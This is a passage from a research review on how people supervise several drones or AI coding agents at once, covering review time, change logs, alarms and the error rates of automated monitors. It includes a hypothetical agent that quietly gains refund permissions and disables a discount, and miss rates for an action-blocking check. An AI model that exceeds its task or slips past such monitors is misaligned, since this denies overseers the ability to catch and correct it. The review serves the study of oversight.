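Even four agents may be too many in practice. An estimate of five assumes the supervisor is busy 100% of the time. If there is no waiting, the supervisor in the example is busy 80% of the time with four agents and 60% with three, so the 70% limit would allow at most three.

### What fan-out leaves out

The formula doesn't account for whether a three-minute review finds the errors. The table shows variations of the example, along with the number of tasks the supervisor could get through in an hour if each run is one task.

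| Case | Minutes alone | Minutes per intervention | Fan-out | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| One minute of waiting | 12 | 3 + 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Agent works at half the speed | 24 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Careful review | 12 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Quick glance | 12 | 1 | 13 | 60 |

By this measure, supervisors score higher the less time they spend reviewing each result. Someone who spends one minute on each can supervise 13 agents, while someone who spends six minutes can supervise only three. Dissanayake's participants took longer when they caught a silent defect, so the difference between a three-minute and a six-minute review could easily affect whether a supervisor catches one.

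This is partly a misuse of the formula. Interaction time means the time needed to restore acceptable performance, and a review that misses a serious error hasn't restored it. A drone operator can see when a stray aircraft is back on course, but a supervisor checking an agent's work for a silent defect stops when the work looks right, so the length of the review doesn't show whether it succeeded. To use fan-out properly for agents, an employer would have to plant known errors and measure how long people need to catch most of them.

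Neglect time has a similar problem, because an agent can fail without stopping. A simple robot stops and waits when it meets a tree, but an agent that misunderstands its task in the fourth minute usually keeps working, perhaps until the twelfth. Its true neglect time is then four minutes, but nobody knows this until later. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that quickly approaches its target while heading into a dead end.

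They also warn against raising neglect time for its own sake. A robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly, but that doesn't mean more work gets done. In the table, a supervisor whose agents run at half speed can handle nine instead of five, yet finishes no more work. Neglect time also depends on trust, because a person who distrusts a robot steps in sooner. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines, since the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

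### Experiments with several drones

The number of drones that people have managed in simulations varies widely with what each drone requires of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which Navy personnel handled up to 12 simulated missiles, which needed no help with flying or landing. In another study, by Ruff and colleagues, people supervised one, two or four drones. When they had to do everything by hand, their performance dropped sharply as the number of drones increased. They did best when software proposed each action and waited for their consent.

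Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting directly by having twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, which was 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Three people worked from a table of times and targets, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. For the remaining three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

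Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, compared with 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator was dealing with them. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in the formula for the busier session, the estimated number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of support.

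The study counted a problem as unnoticed when the operator was doing nothing. This rule is sensible but imperfect, because an inactive operator may be thinking about what to do. The comparison between displays is also weak, with only three people per display. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the most waiting is more reliable because it held in both sessions.

Operators who were warned of busy periods performed worst. They kept trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones and neglected what was happening at the time. The group whose software fired automatically did best on several measures but mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets. A supervisor can have short waits and a high fan-out because the software no longer waits for decisions when it should.

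### Up to 100 delivery drones

Adams and colleagues, from Oregon State University, worked with the delivery company Wing to test whether workload rises with the number of aircraft. Pilots used Wing's own interface with simulated flights around Dallas. The target was 25 to 30 drones in the air at once in one hour-long trial and 80 to 100 in another. In each trial, a crewed aircraft came near the drones, later two did so at once, and finally the weather changed in a way that should have led the pilot to pause operations. The researchers measured workload with the sensors and with ratings during the task, and asked questions to test the pilots' awareness.

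Overall workload didn't differ significantly between conditions and mostly stayed in the normal range. Awareness was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

That claim is too strong, because only six pilots flew the busy trial, and a study that small could miss a real difference. All six also flew it second, when practice might have made it easier. But the result is plausible for this system, because Wing's drones respond to most events without help and the pilots mainly watched the surrounding air traffic. The work depends on the number of decisions, and extra drones hardly added any here. Bad weather, for example, calls for one decision to pause operations, whether 30 drones are flying or 100.

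The evaluation provides less evidence about how well supervisors detect faults. The planned events involved other aircraft and weather, which affect the whole operation, and none involved a subtle fault in one drone among 99 healthy ones. The awareness questions also concerned the traffic and the state of the system. Supervising AI agents is different if each finished task needs its own judgment, because each additional agent then adds as many decisions as the first.

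### Control stations that respond to workload

A control station might adjust as the operator's workload rises and falls. Lim and colleagues built one that does this for six simulated drones and compared it with an ordinary station. Thirty volunteers looked for targets in photographs and had to click the right button before each drone left the area, up to 170 times in a session. The new station showed how many seconds each drone had left, and turned that drone's time bar and control panel red for the last five seconds. It also showed which drone to deal with next, based on the time remaining, the operator's usual speed and where the operator was looking.

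People completed 97.3% of the missions with the new station and 95.4% with the old one, and got 90.4% right instead of 88.4%. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about three extra missions out of 170. Pupil size and another eye measure also suggested a lower workload. However, the new station changed the colors on the screen, which weakens this evidence because pupils react to brightness.

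It is also unclear how much adapting to the operator helped. Only the recommendation used information about the operator. The experiment tested it together with the countdown and the red panels, so the countdown alone could have produced an improvement of this size.

Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wilson and Russell in which the system slowed the drone down when it detected physiological signs of overload in the operator. Operators identified targets better and missed fewer chances to release weapons, but Mitchell and colleagues consider slowing the drone impractical when a mission has to keep to a schedule. An AI agent can usually wait, so software that held back finished work from an overloaded reviewer would be easier to try.

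### ParallelPilot and the supervision of several coding agents

Many software developers already run several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 of them at Microsoft Research. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at a time. The most that anyone had supervised closely was eight sessions, though one developer also sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers often found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and was still waiting for an answer. One developer had forgotten what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it.

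Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to help. Before work starts, it examines the tasks, warns if two of them would change the same file, and suggests which agent should do each task and in what order. While the agents work, it records what they do and shows each task as a card on a dashboard. The card is blue while the agent is running, blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer still replies to each agent in that agent's own window.

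Sixteen developers from the same company each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six tasks in a different project with an ordinary coding assistant. Half used ParallelPilot first.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
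| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

All the differences that Long and colleagues tested were statistically significant except the last two. The measured gain in speed may be too low, because most people ran out of tasks with ParallelPilot, and six of the eight who used it first said they had applied what they learned to the other project. The ratings are less reliable, because the participants knew which tool the researchers had built.

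These results fit the drone experiment well, because unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting there and a blinking card makes problems easier to notice. But the table doesn't show whether the developers caught more errors. The researchers checked that each completed task matched a real change in the code, but the developers didn't have to review that code and weren't tested on what was wrong with it. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant.

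There are hints that the dashboard could make checking worse. One participant was less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely, and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". Some participants had kept track of each agent's work by going from window to window and piecing together what had happened. The dashboard spared them this tedium, but they then knew less about the code when they had to step in.

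This study's evidence about tiredness is self-reported. Before the test, 14 of the 16 developers said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing. A developer interviewed earlier said that after running several sessions for a while, your brain would be "fried quickly". Two 20-minute blocks are too short to show whether developers who feel this way also miss more errors by the end of the afternoon. Research on the vigilance decrement doesn't settle this either, because most of it concerns people watching one quiet display, while these developers were constantly switching between tasks.

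### How developers ration their checking

When agents produce more output than developers can read, the developers have to choose what to check. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 decided partly by what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Checking less when less is at stake is reasonable, provided that the prototype doesn't later become the product.

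They also used shortcuts that are harder to defend. Some read the agent's plan closely and assumed the agent had followed it. Some relied on tests, and one thought nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were good enough. Many skimmed the changes and the agent's explanation of them. Several trusted the agent when the work involved a programming language or library they didn't know, because they couldn't judge the work themselves.

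Each shortcut misses a different kind of error. A developer who checks only the plan won't see that the agent departed from it. Code can pass its tests and still have a defect, as in SilentSwap. Skimming an agent's explanation finds only the errors that the agent has described. A developer who doesn't know the programming language may accept code because it looks normal. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

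Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much, too fast, and they are probably right that exhaustive review isn't realistic. That makes it more important to know which shortcut misses the fewest serious faults. Interviews with developers can't show this, nor can they show how many errors got through.

Corrections add to the workload. When an agent fixes a mistake, it may also change other code, so developers felt they had to review everything again. In the fan-out example, if half of all tasks need one correction and a second three-minute review, the average review time per task rises from 3 minutes to 4.5, not counting the time spent explaining what was wrong.

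### Longer tasks leave more to review

Letting an agent work alone for longer raises the fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time. If the run in the example lasts 24 minutes instead of 12 and the review still takes three, the estimate rises from five agents to nine. But the agent has probably produced about twice as much work, and if the review also takes twice as long, the estimate stays at five. To supervise nine agents, the supervisor would have to check each piece of work half as thoroughly.

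Most reviews are far from complete. Long and colleagues cite a rough estimate from a blog post that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. If an agent wrote 140 lines a minute for 12 minutes, a person reading 40 lines a minute would need 42 minutes to read them all, and would cover about 7% of them in a three-minute review.

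The developers in Dhanorkar's interviews mostly avoided this by giving agents small tasks. They rarely watched an agent live, and may have managed without it because the tasks were small. Breaking a long task into pieces doesn't reduce the total reading, but it lets the developer catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds an hour of work on it. It also means more interruptions, and after each one the developer has to work out again what that agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate the time drone operators spent on this from the rest of the intervention but couldn't, because mouse movements showed when an operator had turned to a drone but not when they had understood its situation.

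## Change logs and replays for catching up after an absence

A supervisor who comes back to a drone or an agent after dealing with another one has to find out what happened in the meantime. Most displays make this hard because they show only the present state. The two main remedies designers have tried are replays, which show the missed period at high speed, and change logs, which list the significant changes that software has detected. When people only had to report changes, a change log worked extremely well and a plain replay didn't help. Results have been much less consistent when people also had other work.

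### Change blindness

People often fail to notice even large changes in front of them, which psychologists call change blindness. A change usually causes a brief flicker or movement that draws the eye, but viewers may miss it if they are looking elsewhere or if many other things are moving. They can then find the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of how it looked before.

A supervisor who was out of the room has missed all of these signals but can still infer some changes easily. If a ship's crew cares about any unknown aircraft closer than 50 miles, and one is now at 48 miles, it has probably just crossed that line. A change in altitude is harder to infer because an aircraft at 5,000 feet may have been there for an hour or may have dropped from 30,000 feet a minute ago, and a display of its current altitude looks the same in both cases.

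Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, review two experiments on this problem, both with simulated aircraft around a warship. In the earlier one, from 2003, undergraduates watched either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with a plain display, comparable to what naval operators used, correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had apparently expected to do better, because their confidence ratings dropped by 26% after they tried the task.

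Three other groups had a list of changes beside the map. The first group had an ordinary text list, which improved performance. The second also had red circles around the changed aircraft on the map, but these didn't improve performance further, probably because the circles looked alike and cluttered the map. The third used CHEX (Change History EXplicit), which linked the list to the map. Clicking on a change highlighted the aircraft, clicking on an aircraft highlighted its changes, and people could sort the list by aircraft or type of change. With 40 aircraft on the screen, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the plain display, and 40% faster than with the circles.

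### Five displays compared

The later experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), compared CHEX with replays. Each of 35 people used one of five displays for three 15-minute scenarios. About 50 aircraft moved slowly across a map, and an average of 36 significant changes occurred in each scenario. Just over half of the changes were aircraft crossing one of three rings around the ship, which people could infer from the aircraft's position. The others included new arrivals, sudden drops in altitude and turns toward the ship. To report a change, people selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its speed.

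The screen went blank five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. People rated their workload during these interruptions.

The plain display showed the map and the details of whichever aircraft the person selected. The second, fast replay, added a button that took the map back to the start of the last interruption and played it forward at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took about six seconds. In the third, the replay also put a red triangle on each aircraft when it changed, then removed the triangles at the end. The fourth had no replay but kept the triangles on the live map until the person reported the change. The fifth, CHEX, added a row to its table for each change, with the time, the aircraft and a short description. The triangles and the new rows both appeared with a popping sound.

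| Display | Significant changes reported | Reports of a change that hadn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 60% | In between |
| Fast replay | 60% | In between |
| Replay with markers | Almost 80% | In between |
| Markers alone | Few missed | Most |
| CHEX | 100% | Fewest |

After an interruption, people took an average of 10 seconds to report each change with CHEX, 23 seconds with the plain display and 32 seconds with fast replay. These times don't include the interruption.

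The results for markers alone show why a log has to describe each change. A triangle drew attention to the right aircraft but didn't indicate whether it had turned, descended or sped up. By the time people looked, the map often showed little of what had changed, so they apparently guessed.

Replay failed because people who can't spot a change among 50 moving aircraft the first time are likely to miss it the second time, and they lose time watching the replay. In an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, people were significantly slower with fast replay than with the plain display. Smallman and St. John write more cautiously in their review that replay "may even be worse than nothing".

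People still pressed the replay button between 31 and 34 times per scenario on average, although there were only five interruptions, and use didn't decline from the first scenario to the last. They pressed it even more often when the replay had markers. St. John and colleagues attribute this to what they call naive realism, the belief that a display works best when it looks like the real scene. Heavy use doesn't prove that people thought replay was helping, since they had no other tool for finding out what they had missed. But these results are another reason not to judge a display by how much people use it.

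### What the success of CHEX proves

The task suited CHEX unusually well. Its table listed the changes that people had to report and left out the ones they had to ignore, so they could nearly copy their answers from it. When a change happened while they were watching, they reported it in about one second on average, which is too fast for someone searching a map of 50 aircraft.

The experiment therefore shows that people can read a short, accurate list much faster and more reliably than they can reconstruct it from a map. The difference was large enough to be convincing even with an average of only seven people per display. But the experiment didn't test whether CHEX helps an officer on a real ship decide what an aircraft is doing and how to respond while also attending to other work.

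### Event timelines for drone supervisors

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought that the 2005 experiment had not tested replay fairly, because people could not control which events they watched again. Their 2006 design combined a replay with a log. A timeline showed an icon for each event, such as a drone changing its route or a new threat area appearing. In one version, clicking an icon brought up the map as it had been at that moment. In the other, people could also choose a period and replay it at about ten times normal speed.

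Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Three had the icons, three had the icons and the replay, and three had neither. Each student had to go to the next room six times and spend about two minutes each time finding places on an online map. When they returned, they dealt with the situation and then reported the critical events they had missed.

Students with either version of the timeline detected 90% of the events, compared with 75% for students without it. With so few students, this difference is only a trend. Their recovery times didn't differ significantly either. Scott and colleagues report that the timeline made responses to simple decisions significantly more accurate, but the result narrowly missed even their lenient threshold (p = 0.102, against a required p < 0.1). The comparison was also demanding, because even students without the timeline had a basic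 log, a list of messages with critical events in red.

One situation in the experiment shows why a supervisor might need the history as well as the present state. A threat area had appeared on a drone's route, and the student had to send the drone around it. Going north was better because the area had been moving south during the interruption, but a student who saw only its current position on the map might have thought south was just as good.

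Several students found the timeline cluttered. They used the threat and target icons when making decisions, but mostly ignored the drone status icons until they had to write their report. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only the events that are relevant to the supervisor's goals.

### Supervising a team of drone operators

In the next studies, participants played a commander who oversaw several drone operators protecting a convoy. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, gave some participants a tablet with a timeline that marked events such as an attack on the convoy or the loss of a drone. Tapping a mark showed the event's details on the main map.

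The 12 participants left the room three times for a minute each. The timeline had no significant overall effect on how quickly they recovered, how well they decided or how much of the convoy's health remained. In the more complex situations, people chose the best action in three of six cases with the timeline and in one of six without it. However, the timeline seemed to slow the five participants with military experience. After a complex change, those with the timeline took an average of 36 seconds to act, and those without it took 11.

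Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, used harder scenarios and a more realistic simulation. This time, people with the timeline recovered from interruptions significantly faster and made significantly more accurate decisions. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, report the same two benefits for a timeline on a separate screen. This is the best evidence that an event timeline can help someone who supervises a team.

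The best place for the timeline is less clear. In a second experiment, Sasangohar gave 14 students with military training a timeline either on the tablet or on the main map. Most said they preferred it on the map, but speed and accuracy did not differ significantly overall. People with the timeline on the map tended to recover more slowly when the decision was simple and faster when it was complex.

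Sasangohar sees a consistent pattern across the studies, with this kind of help speeding recovery when a decision is complex and slowing it when a decision is simple. That would make sense, because someone who can see at once what to do gains nothing from reading the history. But the evidence is thin. In Wan's study, the timeline slowed recovery after complex changes, which contradicts the pattern. Everyone in Sasangohar's second experiment had a timeline, so it can't show whether having one is better than having none. The support for the pattern therefore comes mainly from the nine students in Scott's experiment.

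### When noticing changes is only part of the job

The strongest evidence against change logs comes from Université Laval in Quebec, where researchers built a table like CHEX into a simulation of a naval frigate. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) tested whether the table still worked when people had other things to do.

In the first experiment, 51 students defended the ship against hostile aircraft. For each aircraft on the radar, they had to check five readings and classify it as hostile, uncertain or not hostile. They also had to work out each hostile aircraft's arrival time and fire a missile at it. Meanwhile, aircraft they had already classified could turn hostile. Each student faced 128 of these critical changes in 64 minutes. About half the students had the table.

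The table didn't help students notice the changes. Students with it missed 14.9% and students without it missed 13.2%, which isn't a significant difference. But with the table, hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often, and students rated their mental load at 7.2 out of 10 instead of 6.3.

Eye-tracking data provided a possible explanation. The table did not significantly affect how many changes students missed because they never looked at the aircraft, but it increased how many they missed despite looking. A glance at the aircraft's row in the table also counted as looking, so some students may have read about a change without realizing that it mattered. Students spent only about 2% of their time on the table.

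In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to press a button when an aircraft turned hostile, and the computer worked out the threat level for them. This time, students with the same table missed significantly fewer changes, responded faster and reported a lower mental load (6.0, compared with 7.2 without it). They looked at the table 11.5% of the time.

The first experiment's finding that the table interfered with defending the ship is stronger than its finding that the table had no effect on noticing changes. The researchers counted a change as noticed if the student did anything with the aircraft within 15 seconds, so they could have counted a routine check as noticing. Vallières and colleagues acknowledge that the true miss rates were probably higher. The number of hits on the ship doesn't depend on how they measured noticing.

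The table also differed from the one in the 2005 experiment in that it made no sound and listed every change, although 25 of the 33 changes in each scenario were unimportant. Clutter can't be the whole explanation, because students in the second experiment benefited from the same table. But they had time to search it, unlike the students who were busy defending the ship.

### Interruptions in which nothing important happened

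*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) used the same simulation to study interruptions. Of the 62 students, 20 had the change table, 21 had a display of how soon each aircraft would reach the ship, and 21 had no extra help. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while students answered questions about the mission.

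Students without extra help resumed work fastest, making their first click an average of 2.1 seconds after the interruption, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the change table and 3.0 for those with the arrival display. Students with the table also reported more mental load and time pressure than those without help. Students with the arrival display defended the ship significantly worse, and those with the table also did worse, but not significantly. Both differences in defense appeared whether or not there was an interruption, so they are better evidence about working with a crowded screen than about catching up.

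No aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it. The researchers chose this deliberately, to measure how people regain their concentration without the effect of missed events, so the table never showed anything urgent. The experiment shows that a log can hinder people when nothing important has happened, but it did not test whether a log's benefits would outweigh that hindrance when there is something important to catch up on.

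Eye tracking showed that in the first three seconds after an interruption, students without extra help moved their eyes between different areas of the screen more often than students with added displays. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the added displays overloaded students, who then concentrated on the middle of the radar. A simpler possibility is that people with more on the screen need longer to decide where to look first.

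### Arrows on a ship's control screen

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes a Dutch experiment that compared interrupted and uninterrupted work and found that an aid helped in only one of the two cases. The experiment simulated a computer that holds a ship in position with its own propellers, as on some drilling vessels. An operator has little to do until something goes wrong and then has to take over quickly.

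The 22 students in the experiment monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and propeller power. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach", by applying rules about which readings had changed and which had passed a limit. In some scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. In some scenarios, the software put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly, and the arrow stayed even if the reading then settled.

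| Before the alarm | Correct responses without arrows | Correct responses with arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Doing another task | 58% | 78% |
| Watching the readings | 80% | 70% |

The arrows significantly improved accuracy for people who had been interrupted, bringing it back to about the level of people who had watched throughout without arrows. People who had been watching were less accurate with the arrows, though not significantly, and some complained that the arrows distracted them.

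The arrows didn't restore speed to the same extent. Interrupted students took 24 seconds to respond correctly with the arrows and 26 without them, compared with about 15 seconds for students who had watched without interruption or arrows. van der Kleij and colleagues explain that a person catching up has to find out what changed and also remember what they were doing and why. Arrows and change logs help only with finding out what changed. A supervisor returning to one of several agents may also need a reminder of the instructions they gave it and the question they were about to ask.

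The participants were students with brief training, and each faced only three scenarios of each type. The arrows were also simpler than a log, since they appeared next to the readings people already had to check. This may be why they caused less trouble than the frigate experiments' table, which was off to one side.

### When to show a log

A log is most useful when something important happened during the absence, the current display doesn't show it, and the supervisor has time to read. The 2005 experiment met all three conditions. In the two frigate experiments where the table didn't help, students either had too little time to read it or had missed nothing important.

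Even an unread log takes up part of the screen, and the supervisor has to keep deciding whether to look at it. In the frigate simulation, the table also left slightly less room for the radar, though Vallières and colleagues think this made a negligible difference. They suggest putting the most important changes at the top, making them stand out with stronger colors, or marking them on the radar itself so that people don't have to look away. These suggestions fit the evidence that people ignored the table when they were busy, but the researchers didn't test any of these changes to the display.

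Another option is to show the log only when it is needed, though researchers disagree about when that is. Van der Kleij's results support showing it after an interruption and hiding it otherwise. Hodgetts and colleagues instead suggest removing the extra display just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bringing it back gradually. Van der Kleij's experiment is the better guide to what people need after missing something, because readings actually changed while the students were away. Hiding the log at first would make more sense if a supervisor had to act within a second or two and could read about the rest later.

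### Knowing which changes matter

The best results for change logs depend on software that can identify every significant change. Smallman and St. John say they didn't address how to do this. In their experiments, the simulation produced the changes, so a perfect log was easy to make. For real use, they suggest asking operators for rules, such as reporting an aircraft only when it drops below 10,000 feet.

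An imperfect log can still be worthwhile. If software detects 90% of the significant changes, a supervisor who reads the log but never checks the map will learn of 90% of them, compared with the 60% that people reported in 2005 with the plain display. By this simple reckoning, even software that detected 70% would be an improvement, provided that its false alarms didn't lead people to ignore the log.

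Software misses the kinds of changes that nobody thought to write a rule for. In the 2005 experiment, changes didn't count as significant if the aircraft was flying along a recognized air lane, so an attacker who stayed in one would not have appeared in the table. Someone with only a map might also have missed the attacker, but would have had a reason to keep looking.

Suppose an agent raises the prices in an online shop by 4% while its supervisor is at lunch. The full log has 400 entries, nearly all routine steps such as opening a page or saving a file. A sped-up recording of the agent's browser would show the same steps, and the supervisor would have to spot anything unusual as it went by. A change log could instead list the three differences between the shop's settings before and after: 180 prices went up, a discount for returning customers was switched off, and the agent's account gained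 permission to issue refunds. Each item could link to the step that caused it.

The supervisor would probably question the second and third changes within seconds. But those changes are on the list only because somebody decided beforehand to record discounts and permissions. If the agent had also calculated the new prices from last year's price list, the log would still show 180 price changes, as expected. To find that mistake, the supervisor would have to check some of the prices.

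## Alerts, approval requests and automated recommendations

A change log helps only if the supervisor reads it. An alert, such as a tone or a vibrating wristband, interrupts the supervisor. An approval request also stops the agent's work until the supervisor answers, and a recommendation proposes an answer. In all three, software picks out what deserves attention, so the benefit depends on how often the software is wrong and how people react to its mistakes.

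### Two kinds of dependence

Suppose software watches an agent and sounds an alarm when it detects a risky action. Researchers call it compliance when a supervisor drops other work to look when the alarm sounds, and reliance when a supervisor ignores the agent while the alarm is silent, assuming nothing is wrong. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, credit the distinction to Meyer (2001).

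False alarms should make people less likely to comply with an alarm, because they learn that it often means nothing. When an alarm misses problems, people learn that silence doesn't guarantee safety and go back to checking for themselves, so misses should reduce reliance. Much of an alarm's value comes from reliance, since a supervisor who never looks away saves little time by having one.

### Aids that never fail

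Even a perfect alarm has limits. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) reports an experiment in which 18 licensed pilots, all aviation students, each flew three simulated drone missions of 50 to 70 minutes. The pilots flew to a series of targets and answered questions about them. On the way, they searched the ground for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for system failures, each of which lasted about 30 seconds. They flew one mission without aids. In another, a sound announced each failure and a voice read out the instructions. In the third, an autopilot flew the route. Both aids were completely reliable.

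The sounds helped pilots catch more failures, and respond faster, during ordinary flight. But they made no significant difference once a pilot had zoomed in on a target and was working out what was there. The autopilot also improved the detection of failures during ordinary flight, though not the speed of response. Its clearest benefit was in the search for bunkers. Pilots spotted 90% of the bunkers that came into view with the autopilot and 66% without aids. (The difference looks even larger if one counts every bunker, but that is unfair to the unaided pilots, who strayed off course and never had 28% of the bunkers on their screens.)

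The sounds indirectly helped pilots find bunkers. Without aids, pilots found about half of the bunkers overall but only 17% of those that appeared just after a system failure. With the sounds, pilots finished dealing with the failure sooner and looked back at the ground in time, which prevented most of this drop in detection.

Wickens and Dixon inferred the pilots' workload from how much one task interfered with another, rather than asking pilots to rate it. When a failure occurred during an inspection, pilots took at least as long to finish both tasks as they would have taken to do one after the other. A busy person can learn from a sound that something else needs attention and still lack the capacity to deal with it.

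### What false alarms and misses do to people

Wickens and colleagues then tested unreliable alarms. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups and gave them similar missions with ten system failures each. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

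| Alarm | Failures detected while busy | Seconds to respond while busy | Share of time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 | 19% |

Pilots in every group caught all the failures that happened when they had little else to do. When they were busy, pilots with either of the faulty alarms did worse than pilots with no alarm.

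The group with false alarms missed more than half the failures, even though the alarm had sounded for nearly all of them. Eye tracking showed that this was because they were slow to look at the gauges. They took an average of 16 seconds to look after an alarm, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alarm. They then seem to have spent extra time confirming that the failure was real.

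Pilots with the miss-prone alarm responded quickly when it sounded, but in quiet periods they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did. This left them less time to search the ground, and they found 61% of the hidden targets, compared with 82% for pilots with the perfect alarm. That difference is only a trend, and the exact percentages in the table are also uncertain because each group had about ten pilots and each pilot faced few failures.

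Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, collected more data with a simpler task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a failure occurred in half of them. One alarm sounded for all 40 failures and for 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another sounded for 8 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. Both were therefore right in 60% of trials.

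Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, while those whose alarm missed events took 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with a perfect alarm. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.0 without an alarm, 2.6 with the alarm that missed events and 2.0 with the one that gave false alarms. Students still wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms also reduced reliance. In that group the alarm's silence was always correct, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even while the alarm was silent, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the whole system as faulty. If so, a designer who accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses may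 end up with supervisors who respond slowly to alarms and keep checking when there are none.

### When most flags are wrong

Failures were common in these experiments, but faults in an agent's work may be much rarer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them faulty, and a detector flags 90% of the faulty actions and 5% of the sound ones. The supervisor gets about 59 flags, 9 on faulty actions and about 50 on sound ones. The absence of a flag is far more reliable, since only one of the roughly 940 unflagged actions is faulty.

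The designer can change the threshold, which is how suspicious an action has to look before the detector flags it. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold while the detector's ability to tell faulty actions from sound ones stays the same (a d′ of about 2.9).

| Sound actions flagged | Total flags | Faults flagged, of 10 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 158 | 9.7 | 6% |
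| 5% (the example) | 59 | 9.0 | 15% |
| 1% | 17 | 7.3 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 4.3 | 81% |

Lowering the threshold from the example's value to the one in the top row adds 99 flags and catches less than one more fault. It could also reduce the number of faults the supervisor stops. If a supervisor properly examines only half the flags when 94% of them are wrong, they will stop about five faults. A supervisor who examines every flag at the 1% threshold could stop seven.

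A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, but adding a second stage to the automated check in Claude Code reduced one and increased the other. In tests that Anthropic published, the first stage, a fast filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage, which reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it, cut the wrong flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would raise about 93 flags, 9 of them correct. Both stages together would raise about 12, 8 of them correct.

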